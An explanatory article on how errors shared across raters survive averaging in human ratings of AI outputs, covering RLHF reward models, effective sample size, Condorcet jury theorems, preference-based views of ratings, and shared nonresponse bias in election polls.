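# Correlated Error in Averaged Human Ratings of AI Outputs

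## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Correlated error in averaged ratings is the part of people's mistakes that goes in the same direction across raters, so averaging does not remove it. The idea comes from statistics and survey research. It matters for AI because developers and researchers judge AI systems largely by collecting many people's scores, votes and survey answers, taking the mean or majority, and treating the result as a measurement.

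Averaging works very well for mistakes that vary from person to person. A tired rater may score an answer too low and a generous one may score it too high, but with enough raters these errors cancel out. If most raters share a false belief, their errors don't cancel, and adding more raters only makes the wrong average look more precise. Opinion polls have a similar problem when people's willingness to respond is correlated with their answers, which statisticians measure as the data defect correlation.

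### From a rating to a trained model

A rater is a person who scores, compares or answers questions about an AI output. An item is what the rater judges, such as one answer or a pair of answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how to sleep better. One model replies in a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark. Another lays out a plan under headings, with a numbered list for tonight, a second list of daily habits and a closing suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), a rater might give the first answer a 3 and the second a 5. If asked only to choose between the two, the same rater would pick the second. The scores and the choice are both preference ratings.

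Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such ratings to train language models. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model to answer users' questions, then collect preference ratings and fit a reward model to them. The reward model, usually a further-trained copy of the language model, takes any answer and returns a single number that predicts how much raters would like it. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model towards answers that score well. No rater has to look at these answers, so a habit that raters shared can pass through the reward model into the finished system.

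The ratings that start this process carry less information than they appear to. Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer in a pair only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. In its early work on Claude models, Anthropic had raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-step scale, then reduced each mark to a win or loss before training the reward model.

Researchers also use averaged ratings as a standard for comparison. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI models acting as judges favour their own answers, had three trained raters score every answer and used their mean score as the standard. The raters' average accuracy was 91 percent when checked against a more experienced team on 210 items, and all three agreed in 81 percent of cases. Both are good checks against carelessness, but the first cannot catch a mistake that the experienced team also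 makes, and the second cannot catch one that all three raters share.

### The error of an average

The target is the quantity the ratings should measure, such as the accuracy of an answer on a scale from 0 to 100. One rater's score has three parts.

rating = target + shared error + random error

The shared error on an item is the error its raters have in common, whether or not they confer. The random error varies unpredictably from rater to rater. Averaging many ratings shrinks the random error but leaves the target and the shared error unchanged.

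Which part of a rating is error depends on what the rating is meant to measure. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that variation among human labels is not always noise to remove, since two people who disagree about which answer is friendlier may each be right about their own taste. The arithmetic below treats ratings as measures of accuracy, because an answer's accuracy does not depend on who reads it.

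Let s be the typical size of one rater's error and r the correlation between two raters' errors over many items, and suppose for now that the errors average out to zero over those items. Add up the errors of n raters, square the sum and divide by n². The square consists of n² products. In n of them a rater's error multiplies itself, which gives s² on average. In the other n(n−1), one rater's error multiplies another's, which gives r·s². So

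variance of the mean = [n·s² + n(n−1)·r·s²] / n² = s²(1 + (n−1)r) / n

The same expression, rearranged, is r·s² + (1−r)·s²/n. The second term is the random error, which goes to zero as the number of raters grows. The first term does not depend on n, so adding raters does not reduce it.

Suppose one rater is typically off by 20 points and the correlation is only 0.1.

| Raters | Typical error of the mean (points) | Effective sample size | Error that the raters' scatter suggests (points) |
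|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 9.99 | 0.2 |

The first ten raters remove most of the error that averaging can remove. The next ninety reduce the error by about two points, and the 9,900 after that reduce it by 0.3. The effective sample size is the number of independent, unbiased ratings that would give the same expected squared error. It equals n/(1 + (n−1)r) and never exceeds 1/r, which is 10 here, however large n is. The idea goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds of this kind for information sources in general and found that a set of dependent sources provides no more information than some smaller number of independent ones.

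People get misled in the last column of the table because analysts usually calculate an error bar by dividing the spread of the raters' scores on an item by the square root of n. A shared error moves all the scores together, so it adds nothing to their spread. With 10,000 raters, the analyst reports a margin of 0.2 points around an average that is typically off by 6.3 points.

Even very small correlations can matter when the difference to be detected is small. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) rearranged the formula to calculate how many votes are needed to compare two AI models. Detecting a 55–45 preference nine times out of ten takes 1,051 independent votes, or 1,174 if the correlation among votes is 0.0001. If the correlation is 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because they can never be worth more than 1/r, or 1,000, independent votes.

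Lee also looked for such correlation in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and found almost none. Error bars that allowed for correlation between votes on the same prompt were practically the same as ordinary ones. This result is not reassuring, because Arena users rarely submit the same prompt twice, so the data contain few pairs of votes in which a correlation could show. Also, a bias common to all voters shifts the vote share itself, so no measure of scatter around that share can detect it.

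Researchers have directly measured the ceiling for AI judges, and it is low. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) put the same question to the same model ten times and found the ten ratings worth between one and two independent ones. For the most repetitive model, doubling the number of ratings to twenty raised the effective sample size from 1.116 to 1.123. Using different models seems to help less than one would hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth two independent votes. The formula also applies to human raters, but these figures do not, because people differ from one another in ways that copies of a program do not.

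### Why raters who never confer err together

Researchers usually have raters work alone, without seeing each other's scores. This prevents copying, but errors can still be correlated when raters share a misconception. Averaging relies on independent errors, meaning that one rater's error gives no clue to another's. If an answer states that humans use only a tenth of their brains, raters who have heard this all their lives will mark it correct, even though each rates it in private.

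Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, list shared biases, similar backgrounds and similar experience as the ordinary sources of such correlation among experts. A less obvious source is the material being judged. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model the correlation between two judges as the product of five things, including the number of cues available, the weight each judge puts on them and how reliably the judge applies those weights. Of the five, the strength of the correlation among the cues mattered most.

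Raters who cannot verify a medical claim in an AI answer might judge the answer by signs of quality instead. One rater might rely on a confident tone and another on a tidy layout. If confident answers also tend to be tidy, the two raters would misjudge the same answers, even though they have never met and use different cues.

Instructions can also lead raters to make the same error, which averaging doesn't remove. OpenAI had 15 raters score summaries of news articles on seven-point scales, using guidance reprinted in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025). For overall quality, OpenAI told raters to give a high score if they found it hard to think of ways to improve the summary. A rater who misses a false sentence will see nothing to improve, and a falsehood that is hard for one person to spot is usually hard for others too, so a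 whole panel can follow this sensible rule faithfully and give an inaccurate summary the same high score.

People who read averaged ratings have trouble noticing correlated error. In three experiments reported in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007), participants combined opinions from several advisors. Agreement among the advisors was one of the best predictors of participants' confidence. Overlap in the advisors' cues did not affect that confidence, even though it determines how much evidence their agreement provides.

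### How shared error falls across items

The variance formula gives the typical size of a shared error, but not which items the error pushes up and which it pushes down, and the damage depends on that direction. For example, three answers, A, B and C, might have true accuracies of 40, 60 and 80 points, and so many raters that the random error has gone.

The mildest case is a constant shift. The raters are all too generous by the same amount.

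| Answer | Target | Shared error | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +10 | 50 |
| B | 60 | +10 | 70 |
| C | 80 | +10 | 90 |

Every score is off by ten points, but the differences between scores and the ranking are correct. If raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them, the shift affects both answers equally and cancels out. The shift therefore matters when estimating how accurate a model is, but not when only deciding which model is better.

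Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, show both halves of this in a simulation. They scored students' study goals for how specific they were, from 0 to 2, and related the scores to the students' performance. Adding one point to every score left the estimated slope at 0.49, but the scores now ran up to 3. Someone without the true labels could not tell whether to subtract a point throughout or to conclude that the sample contained no vague goals. (Random error did more harm to the slope, cutting it to 0.29. With a single noisy score per item, more items do not cure that.)

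The correlation r also does not capture a constant shift, because it measures only how errors vary around their mean. The square of the shift must be added to the shared variance. In the earlier example the shared variance was 40, and a shift of ten points adds 100, for a total of 140. The typical error then cannot fall below 11.8 points, and the ceiling on the effective sample size drops from ten ratings to just under three.

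One rater's harshness averages out if each rater scores every system equally often, but it distorts the comparison if some systems happen to get the harsher raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed the OpenAI summaries with a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity and use of the scale. A model named T5 ranked first among the AI systems in the raw averages, but fell below two models trained with human feedback after the adjustment. The new order is tentative, because they call the work a proof of concept and had to fit each system separately when a joint version would not run. The method also works by comparing raters with each other, so it cannot detect a severity shared by all 15.

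An error is more serious when it is correlated with the trait, meaning that its size or direction depends on the target itself. In this case, raters score weak answers too high and strong answers too low. The pattern has a mild form and a severe form.

| Answer | Target | Weak form: error | Average rating | Strong form: error | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +10 | 50 | +25 | 65 |
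| B | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 80 | −10 | 70 | −25 | 55 |

In the weak form, the ranking stays the same, but the gap between best and worst halves from 40 points to 20. The mean over all three answers is still 60, so checking the overall level would not reveal the compression. Compression also increases the number of votes needed to compare answers. By Lee's rule of thumb, that number is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin (how far the winner's share exceeds one half), so halving the margin quadruples the votes needed.

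In the strong form, the raters' shared error falls by more than one point for each point that accuracy rises, so the averaged ratings rank less accurate answers above more accurate ones. This would require raters to dislike something that comes with quality. It could happen with hard questions, where the accurate answer expresses uncertainty and raters mistake confidence for knowledge.

Compression can occur simply because some raters keep to the middle of the scale, a habit that psychometricians call centrality. On a seven-point scale, they use 3, 4 and 5. The end of a scale can also compress ratings. Fang and colleagues list ten scores that a language model gave to study goals, next to the experts' scores. Seven of the model's scores were one point too high and none was too low, but the average shift depended on the experts' score. The two goals that experts scored 0 received 1 on average,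 the six they scored 1 received about 1.8, and the two they scored 2 received 2, the top of the scale. A true gap of two points therefore became a gap of one. Ten scores from a language model prove nothing about people, but any rater who tends to score generously on a bounded scale will face the same limit.

In the remaining pattern, the error varies with some other feature of the item. For example, raters might add 0.2 points for every word above 200 and subtract 0.2 for every word below.

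| Answer | Words | Target | Shared error | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 40 | +10 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 60 | −20 | 40 |
| C | 250 | 80 | +10 | 90 |

The overall mean is again 60, but this time the error is uncorrelated with accuracy. A and C are equally long, so the 40-point difference between them is unchanged. B is short, so it falls from second place to last. Whether a difference is right depends on which two answers are compared, and readers can't tell from the ratings which differences are wrong.

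Length is the usual example because it plausibly biases ratings. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting among the biases of preference data, along with a tendency to judge an answer by its opening and a preference for answers that flatter or agree with the user. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and to counter in training than the others. The two answers about sleep differ in length and formatting. A panel that prefers the long, well-laid-out plan may have recognised better advice or may have rewarded the layout, and the votes would look the same in either case.

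With more raters, the mean is more likely to put A above B in the last table, although A is the less accurate answer. If each score has the random error of the earlier example, about 19 points, and the errors follow a bell curve, a single rater who scores both answers will put A above B about 65 times in 100. The mean of 25 raters will do so about 97 times in 100, and the mean of 100 raters practically always.

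## Three views of what an average of ratings measures

When a hundred raters put a long answer above a shorter, more accurate one, their ranking is wrong as a measure of accuracy but correct as a measure of what readers like. There are three views of what the average measures, and each has a good argument behind it. On the aggregation view, enough separate ratings add up to a sound measure. On the shared-error view, averaging makes a common mistake look precise. On the preference view, what people prefer is itself the target, so a common leaning is not an error.

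### The aggregation view

The classic evidence comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median of 787 legible guesses was 1,207 pounds, 0.8 percent above the ox's weight of 1,198. He had copied some of the numbers wrongly, however. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the true weight 1,197. The mean, which Galton gave only later in reply to a reader's letter, was also 1,197.

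Most individual guesses were far less accurate than the mean, with a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If the errors were independent and centred on the truth, the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by 62/√787, or 2.2 pounds, so an exact hit was lucky but not astonishing. Galton also had reasons to expect good guesses. The fee discouraged jokers, the prize encouraged effort, and the competitors included butchers and farmers. The competitors' shared error was evidently close to zero for this ox, but it might not be for another.

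The general argument is older. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. If every juror has the same chance p of being right, p is above one half, and the jurors' successes are independent, then the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and its chance of being right approaches 1. For an odd number of jurors n, the chance is

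P(majority right) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than n/2

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i jurors are right. With 101 jurors who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. The share of correct votes settles near 60 percent as the jury grows, and the majority only needs that share to exceed 50. A small individual advantage is therefore enough if the group is large. About ten thousand jurors who are right 51 percent of the time do as well as the 101.

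Arrhenius and Markström (2024) explain in *More, better or different?* that the large-jury result holds even if accuracy varies from juror to juror, as long as average accuracy stays above one half by some fixed amount.

A similar theorem covers scores on a scale, which are closer to what raters of AI outputs usually give. The Stanford entry reports a result by Morreau (2021) that the median of many independent grades is reliable if a rater's chance of giving the correct grade is larger than the gap between the chances of grading too high and too low. Suppose an answer deserves a 3 out of 5, and 40 percent of raters give it a 3, 45 percent go higher and 15 percent go lower. The gap is 30 percentage points, less than 40, so the median of a large panel will be 3 even though most raters are wrong. The condition is harder to meet at the ends of the scale. Nobody can grade a perfect answer too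 high, so more than half of the raters must give it a 5.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a study of combining human and machine decisions, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have found the unweighted majority vote surprisingly hard to beat consistently, even with methods that give better judges more weight. Those methods have to estimate who the better judges are, and the estimates are noisy when there is little data. The majority vote avoids this source of error because it doesn't need those estimates.

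Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, showed that a weaker claim holds even when judges are biased and their judgements are correlated in any pattern, whereas all of the above seems to require independent judges who lean towards the truth. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgements has a smaller expected squared error than the judgement of one member drawn at random.

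Suppose an answer deserves 50 points and two raters give it 60 and 80. Their errors are 10 and 30, so a rater drawn with equal chances has an average squared error of (100 + 900)/2, or 500. The simple average of the scores is 70, which is off by 20, for a squared error of 400. The difference of 100 is the variance of the two scores around their mean. Because a variance is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of a randomly drawn rater, and it is smaller whenever the raters disagree.

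If the draw favours skilled members, a simple average can do worse than the draw. Davis-Stober and colleagues prove that a weighted average, with some set of weights fixed in advance, will still do at least as well. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives an example in which two experts, each right 90 percent of the time, vote with three laypeople, each right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 88 percent of the time, which is worse than either expert alone. If each expert's vote counts three times as much as a layperson's, the figure rises to 93 percent, because the laypeople's votes then affect the result only when the experts disagree.

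But a mean can be more accurate than one rater and still be wrong. In the example with two raters, it is still 20 points too high. Davis-Stober and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Simmons and colleagues (2011), who had made people's sports predictions more biased by changing the betting information they saw. The crowd beat the individual in every version of the experiment, but its predictions were not particularly accurate. This result supports using the mean of ten ratings over one rater's score, but it is little help to a developer who wants to know whether an answer is accurate.

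When the total time is fixed, several hurried raters may do worse than one careful rater. Arrhenius and Markström compare one voter who has all the available time with three voters who each have a third of it. They assume that accuracy starts at one half and rises steadily with study. If everyone learns at the same speed, the single voter does better until there is enough time for all three to become perfectly accurate. The group does better at every time budget only if its members learn more than three times as fast as the single voter, for example because they teach each other.

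### The shared-error view

Condorcet's theorem has a converse for jurors who are each right less than half the time. If 101 independent jurors are each right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. Owen, Grofman and Feld, in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, extended this to jurors of unequal accuracy. When their average accuracy is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the jury grows. In a small jury, the majority can still be right more than half the time. For example, if three jurors are right 80 percent of the time and two are never right, their average accuracy is 48 percent, but the majority is right 51 percent of the time.

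The shared-error view requires only that most raters are wrong on some items, not that raters are usually wrong. Suppose jurors are right 60 percent of the time overall, but on a fifth of the questions a shared misleading cue, such as a confident tone, cuts their accuracy to 30 percent. Their accuracy on the other questions must then be 67.5 percent, since 0.8 × 67.5 + 0.2 × 30 = 60. The jurors never confer, and their votes on each question are independent. The majority of a large jury will be right on nearly all of the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones, so its accuracy will stay at about 80 percent however many jurors are added.

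The size of the majority does not show whether the majority is right. About 67% of the votes go to the correct answer on the ordinary questions, while 70% go against it on the misleading ones. Anyone who took a larger majority as a sign of greater certainty would therefore be more confident in the wrong answers.

In general, a very large jury is right about as often as the shared circumstances point most jurors towards the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) built this into a jury theorem whose conclusion is that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Adding jurors increases reliability, but the limit it approaches is below certainty unless people are better than chance on every kind of question. The increase also depends on the assumption that jurors beat chance by any given margin at least as often as they fall short of it by the same margin.

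The votes in the example are independent once the cue is fixed, so Condorcet's original theorem can be applied question by question, but on the misleading questions its converse applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence. Votes are independent only if one fixes everything that influences several jurors at once, such as shared evidence and concepts. But sorting questions that finely also picks out kinds of question on which people are usually wrong.

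Another way to handle dependence is to leave it in and measure it. Ladha did this in 1992, and Arrhenius and Markström restate the result. Let d be the number of correct votes the jury expects beyond half, and let σ² be the variance of the number of correct votes, including the covariance between every pair of jurors. Then

P(majority right) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

Condorcet's conclusion does not require strict independence. It still holds if the average correlation shrinks fast enough as the jury grows, because the bound then approaches 1. If the correlation settles at a positive value, the bound stays below 1, because the shared part of the variance remains, as it does when ratings are averaged.

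The bound is conservative because it uses only correlations between pairs. For 101 independent jurors who are each right 60 percent of the time, it guarantees that the majority is right at least 81 percent of the time, but the true figure is 98 percent. In the example with the misleading cue, where the correlation between two jurors' successes is about 0.09, it guarantees only 29 percent, but the true figure is 80 percent.

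The same correlation can do more damage when it comes from copying. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies jurors who sometimes copy an outside source, such as a website they all read, and otherwise judge for themselves. If the source is as accurate as the jurors, the correlation between their votes is the square of the chance of copying. Jurors who copy 30 percent of the time therefore have a correlation of 0.09, about the same as in the cue example. The table gives the percentage of questions the majority gets right.

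| Jurors | Independent, 60% accurate | Independent, 40% accurate | 60% on average, misled on a fifth of questions | 60% on average, copying 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 11 | 75 | 25 | 73 | 68 |
| 101 | 98 | 2 | 80 | 62 |
| 1,001 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 60 |

When the copied source is wrong, a juror is right only 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent of the time, so the majority of a large jury usually repeats the source's mistake. Eleven jurors are more accurate than 101, and a thousand are no more accurate than one. Jury size can have a different effect under other patterns of dependence. Kaniovski (2008) describes a model in which enlarging a correlated jury can hurt at first and helps only beyond a certain size. Predicting how a large panel will do therefore requires knowing on which items the raters' errors coincide, as well as their average accuracy and the correlation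 between them.

With 11 jurors, the independent and misled columns differ by only two points. Raters could easily look independent in a small trial, and the developer would see a large difference only after paying for the bigger panel.

Romaniega Sancho considers what to expect when nothing is known about the voters. He assumes that each voter's accuracy is drawn from a distribution centred on one half, and proves that Condorcet's conclusion then fails with probability 1, even if the voters are independent. The assumption is pessimistic for most rating tasks, since people usually know something about the subject. But the result shows that the optimistic conclusion requires evidence that the raters are competent, however many raters there are.

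### The preference view

Many questions that developers ask about AI outputs have no factual answer, unlike the weight of Galton's ox or whether a defendant committed a crime. A rater may have to decide which of two wedding toasts is warmer, or how blunt an assistant should be about a bad poem. If 70 percent of people prefer the gentler comment on the poem, there is no fact for them to be wrong about, and their shared preference is what the developer wanted to find out.

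Jury theorems do not apply to questions of preference, because they require a correct answer that exists independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that judgements of taste may simply express desires, and that the status of moral judgements is disputed. Karge distinguishes two aims of voting, following a fair procedure and finding the truth. On the preference view, collecting ratings is more like holding an election than estimating an ox's weight, so it makes sense to ask whether everyone had an equal say.

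Galton mixed the two aims. He chose the median for reasons of fairness, because it gave every competitor one vote and a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. But the median was a slightly worse estimate of the ox's weight than the mean, which was exactly right, while the median was off by 11 pounds.

The preference view changes what counts as bias. A researcher who wants to measure accuracy has to remove any points raters add for length, but on the preference view those points belong in the average, because people who enjoy a fuller answer are not making a mistake. Calling their preference a bias assumes that someone else knows better what they should want.

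This argument is strongest for tone and style. Someone who likes short answers will probably still like them after checking the facts. The argument is weaker when a preference depends on a belief about facts. A programmer might prefer one piece of code to another because it looks as if it will work, then run both and change her mind. Her first choice was both a preference and a mistaken prediction. The Stanford entry describes jury theorems for such cases, in which each voter judges what is best for themselves and the correct vote differs from person to person. Voters can be wrong about their own interests, and if the same thing misleads them all, shared error is a problem on the preference view too.

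The view also requires raters to have reasonably stable preferences, which some ratings do not express. If the goal is to measure a population's preferences, the raters must also represent that population, because a panel drawn from one part of it can agree perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

In a pluralist variant of the preference view, disagreement is information too. Suppose half the raters give a blunt reply 5 out of 5 and half give it 1, while everyone gives a bland reply 3. Both replies have a mean of 3, though no rater gave the blunt one that score. A developer who saw only the means would think the replies equally good, but seeing the full set of scores might lead them to let users choose a tone.

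A 60–40 vote split could mean that everyone leans slightly towards one answer and might choose differently tomorrow, or that 60 percent of people always want one kind of answer and 40 percent always want the other. In the second case, a model that learns to satisfy the majority will disappoint the same minority every time. Researchers can't distinguish the cases from one vote per person, but they could by asking the same people again.

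Pluralists and defenders of aggregation both value a varied panel, but for different reasons. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that the best person to add to a crowd is one whose judgements are as negatively correlated with the others' as possible, because opposite errors cancel. Pluralists consider the disagreement part of the result, so in their view cancelling it removes information the panel was meant to provide.

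### Where the views part

The views differ on four points, the most basic of which is the target, or what the ratings are supposed to measure. Instructions to raters often leave this open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a presidential election, where voters might be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. The question "Which answer is better?" is ambiguous in the same way. One rater may choose the answer she believes and another the answer he enjoys reading, and the average then mixes two quantities. The same ratings can measure one target well and the other poorly, so the preference view may be right about tone and wrong about medical advice.

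People who agree that accuracy is the target can disagree about how large the shared error is in ratings of AI outputs. In Karge's model, jurors who are right 60 percent of the time keep Condorcet's guarantee only if they copy the common source less than one time in six, which corresponds to a correlation below about 0.03. Whether real raters are above or below such a threshold depends on the raters, the items and the instructions, so it cannot be derived from the theorems.

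A third dispute is whether shared error cancels in comparisons. If raters overrate every answer by the same amount, the error cancels, so a defender of aggregation can accept that raters are too generous and still trust the ranking. But the effect of a misleading cue cancels only if both answers contain it equally. If one model writes more confidently than the other, the effect of that extra confidence remains in the comparison.

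Without a known answer, agreement among raters is not enough to rule out shared error. Berger and colleagues note that accurate judges agree with each other more often, so agreement can stand in for accuracy when no answer key exists. But this requires individual judges to be better than chance, and on a misleading item they are not. The political theorist Robert Goodin and a co-author consider a large vote that splits 60 to 40. On Condorcet's assumptions, the voters' average accuracy must be either 60 percent or 40 percent, and "We still have to decide which." The votes are identical in the two cases, so deciding requires outside evidence, such as an expert check on some of the items. On the preference view, no expert can supply the answer, but a researcher can still ask the same people again, or tell them more about the facts and see whether they change their minds.

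## Nonresponse in election polls and large surveys

Election polls are a good test of shared error because the true result is later known. Several firms ask different people the same question in the same weeks, and each firm reports an average. After the votes are counted, researchers can calculate how far off each poll was and how much of the error was common to all of them. Preference ratings are rarely checked this way.

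The test has flaws, because some people change their minds after the interview and pollsters have to guess which respondents will vote. But the main worry in recent years has been nonresponse bias, which arises when people who respond would answer the question differently from people who don't. About 30 years ago, roughly one in three Americans answered pollsters' calls, according to Straight Arrow's *Inside America’s political polling problem* (2026), but now fewer than one in 50 of the people the New York Times calls for its polls respond. A low response rate does not by itself bias a poll. If supporters of both candidates ignore the pollster equally often, the people who answer will still split in the right proportion.

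### How much error polls of one election share

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues collected 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. Compared with the election results, the polls' figures for the Republican share of the two-party vote had a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 3.5 points. A poll of 800 people usually comes with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points, which implies a root mean square error of only about 1.8. The stated 95 percent intervals contained the result for 73 percent of Senate polls, 74 percent of polls for governor and 88 percent of presidential polls.

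Polls of the same election tend to share errors that averaging does not remove. To test whether noise in individual polls could explain the errors in poll averages, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated polls with no shared error but twice the variance of random samples. The averages of these simulated polls came closer to the election results than the averages of real polls did, especially in races for senator and governor. The researchers then fitted a model in which every election has a bias common to all its polls, and each poll adds some scatter. The estimated common bias had an average size of 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. When they fitted the model to simulated polls without any common bias, the estimate was 0.2 points.

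Averaging more polls does not reduce this part of the error. If the shared errors follow a bell curve and average 2.1 points in size, their root mean square is about 2.6 points. That accounts for roughly half of the squared error of a single Senate poll, whose root mean square error was 3.7 points, so the errors of two polls of the same race have a correlation of about 0.5. By a rough calculation using the formula for ratings, any number of Senate polls of the same race is worth at most about two independent polls.

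Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest several reasons why polls share a bias. Different firms miss the same groups, use similar rules to guess who will vote and correct for nonresponse in similar ways, so one surprise on election day can make all their polls wrong. Respondents might also misreport their intentions. In states with races for two offices in the same year, the biases in the two sets of polls were also correlated, at 0.39 to 0.50.

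Actual error was twice the stated error in these polls, but this ratio is not a general rule, as Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the paper, agreed in a discussion below the blog post *Survey Statistics*. The ratio grows with sample size because a larger sample reduces only the stated error. In the same discussion, researchers who had extended the model to 6,375 Senate polls from 1990 to 2022 reported a trend towards smaller but more uniform errors.

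One finding favours the aggregation view. Across all 608 elections, the polls' errors centred near zero and did not lean towards either party. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues would have found a constant lean surprising, because pollsters have strong reasons to notice and correct one. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), the polling profession's review, shows the same pattern over a longer period. It measures error on the margin between the candidates, so one-point errors in opposite directions on the two candidates' shares count as two points. The table gives its figures for national presidential polls in the last two weeks of each campaign. A plus sign means polls overstated support for the Democrat.

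| Election | Average size of one poll's error (points) | Error of the average of all polls (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | −3.3 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | +1.4 |
| 2008 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | −3.0 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | +1.0 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | +3.7 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | +2.5 |

In 2008 the polls missed in both directions, and averaging removed almost all of the error. In 2012, 2020 and 2024 nearly all of them missed on the same side, so the average was hardly better than a typical poll. The last column averages only 0.3 points over the seven elections. The aggregation view therefore works well for someone who averages over many elections, but most people want to know about the next one, and the polls alone do not show whether their errors will cancel.

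Pollsters cannot safely correct a poll by subtracting the previous election's error, because the error can change direction. Polls overstated support for Democrats in three presidential elections in a row, then understated it in the 2026 midterms. According to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), polls understated the Democratic margin by at least two points in 23 of 27 races for governor and senator, and by about four points on average.

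Errors of this size are harmless for many purposes. Gelman (2021), in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, puts the upper bound on error for most national pre-election polls at about four percentage points. A poll that finds two-thirds of Americans in favour of legal marijuana could be off by that much and still correctly show majority support. Shared error is a problem when the two sides are close, as candidates in a swing state usually are.

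### How a small difference in response becomes a large error

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error of a sample average. It applies to one survey, whereas the model above describes many polls, and it shows why a huge sample can still give an inaccurate estimate. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) defines the terms. In a population of N people, Y is a person's answer, such as 1 if they support a candidate and 0 if they do not. R is 1 if the survey records the person's answer and 0 otherwise. If the survey records n answers, the share of the population in the sample is f = n/N, which is also the mean of R.

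The sample mean adds up Y over the people with R = 1 and divides by n. This is the same as taking the mean of R·Y over the whole population and dividing by f. Subtracting the population mean gives

error = (mean of R·Y − f × mean of Y) / f = covariance of R and Y / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Write σ for the standard deviation of Y, or how widely answers vary in the population, and ρ for the correlation between R and Y. Then

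error = ρ × √(f(1−f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

The correlation ρ is called the data defect correlation. The formula is derived without assumptions about how people entered the sample, so it holds for every survey in which the recorded answers are true.

Suppose 1 percent of a country's 250 million adults answer a survey, and half of all adults support a candidate. Then f is 0.01 and σ is 0.5. If ρ is −0.005, the error is −0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about −0.025. Even with 2.5 million answers, the survey understates the candidate's support by about 2.5 percentage points.

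A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the survey's squared error and solving for n gives the effective sample size.

effective sample size = σ² / error² = f / ((1−f) × ρ²) ≈ 400

The 2.5 million answers are worth no more than 400 answers from people chosen at random.

A correlation of 0.005 looks negligible, and in terms of behaviour it is tiny. It means that 95 of every 10,000 supporters answer the survey, compared with 105 of every 10,000 other people. Supporters then make up 95 of every 200 respondents, or 47.5 percent. If the survey organisation doubled its invitations and both groups responded at the same rates, it would get 190 answers for every 210, and the error would still be 2.5 points. (The data defect correlation would rise to −0.007, which can make it look as if the sampling had become worse.)

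Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically about 1/√N in size, or 0.00006 in this population. The usual margin of error assumes a correlation this small. Here the actual correlation is about 80 times larger, so the actual error is also about 80 times what an analyst would expect from 2.5 million randomly sampled answers.

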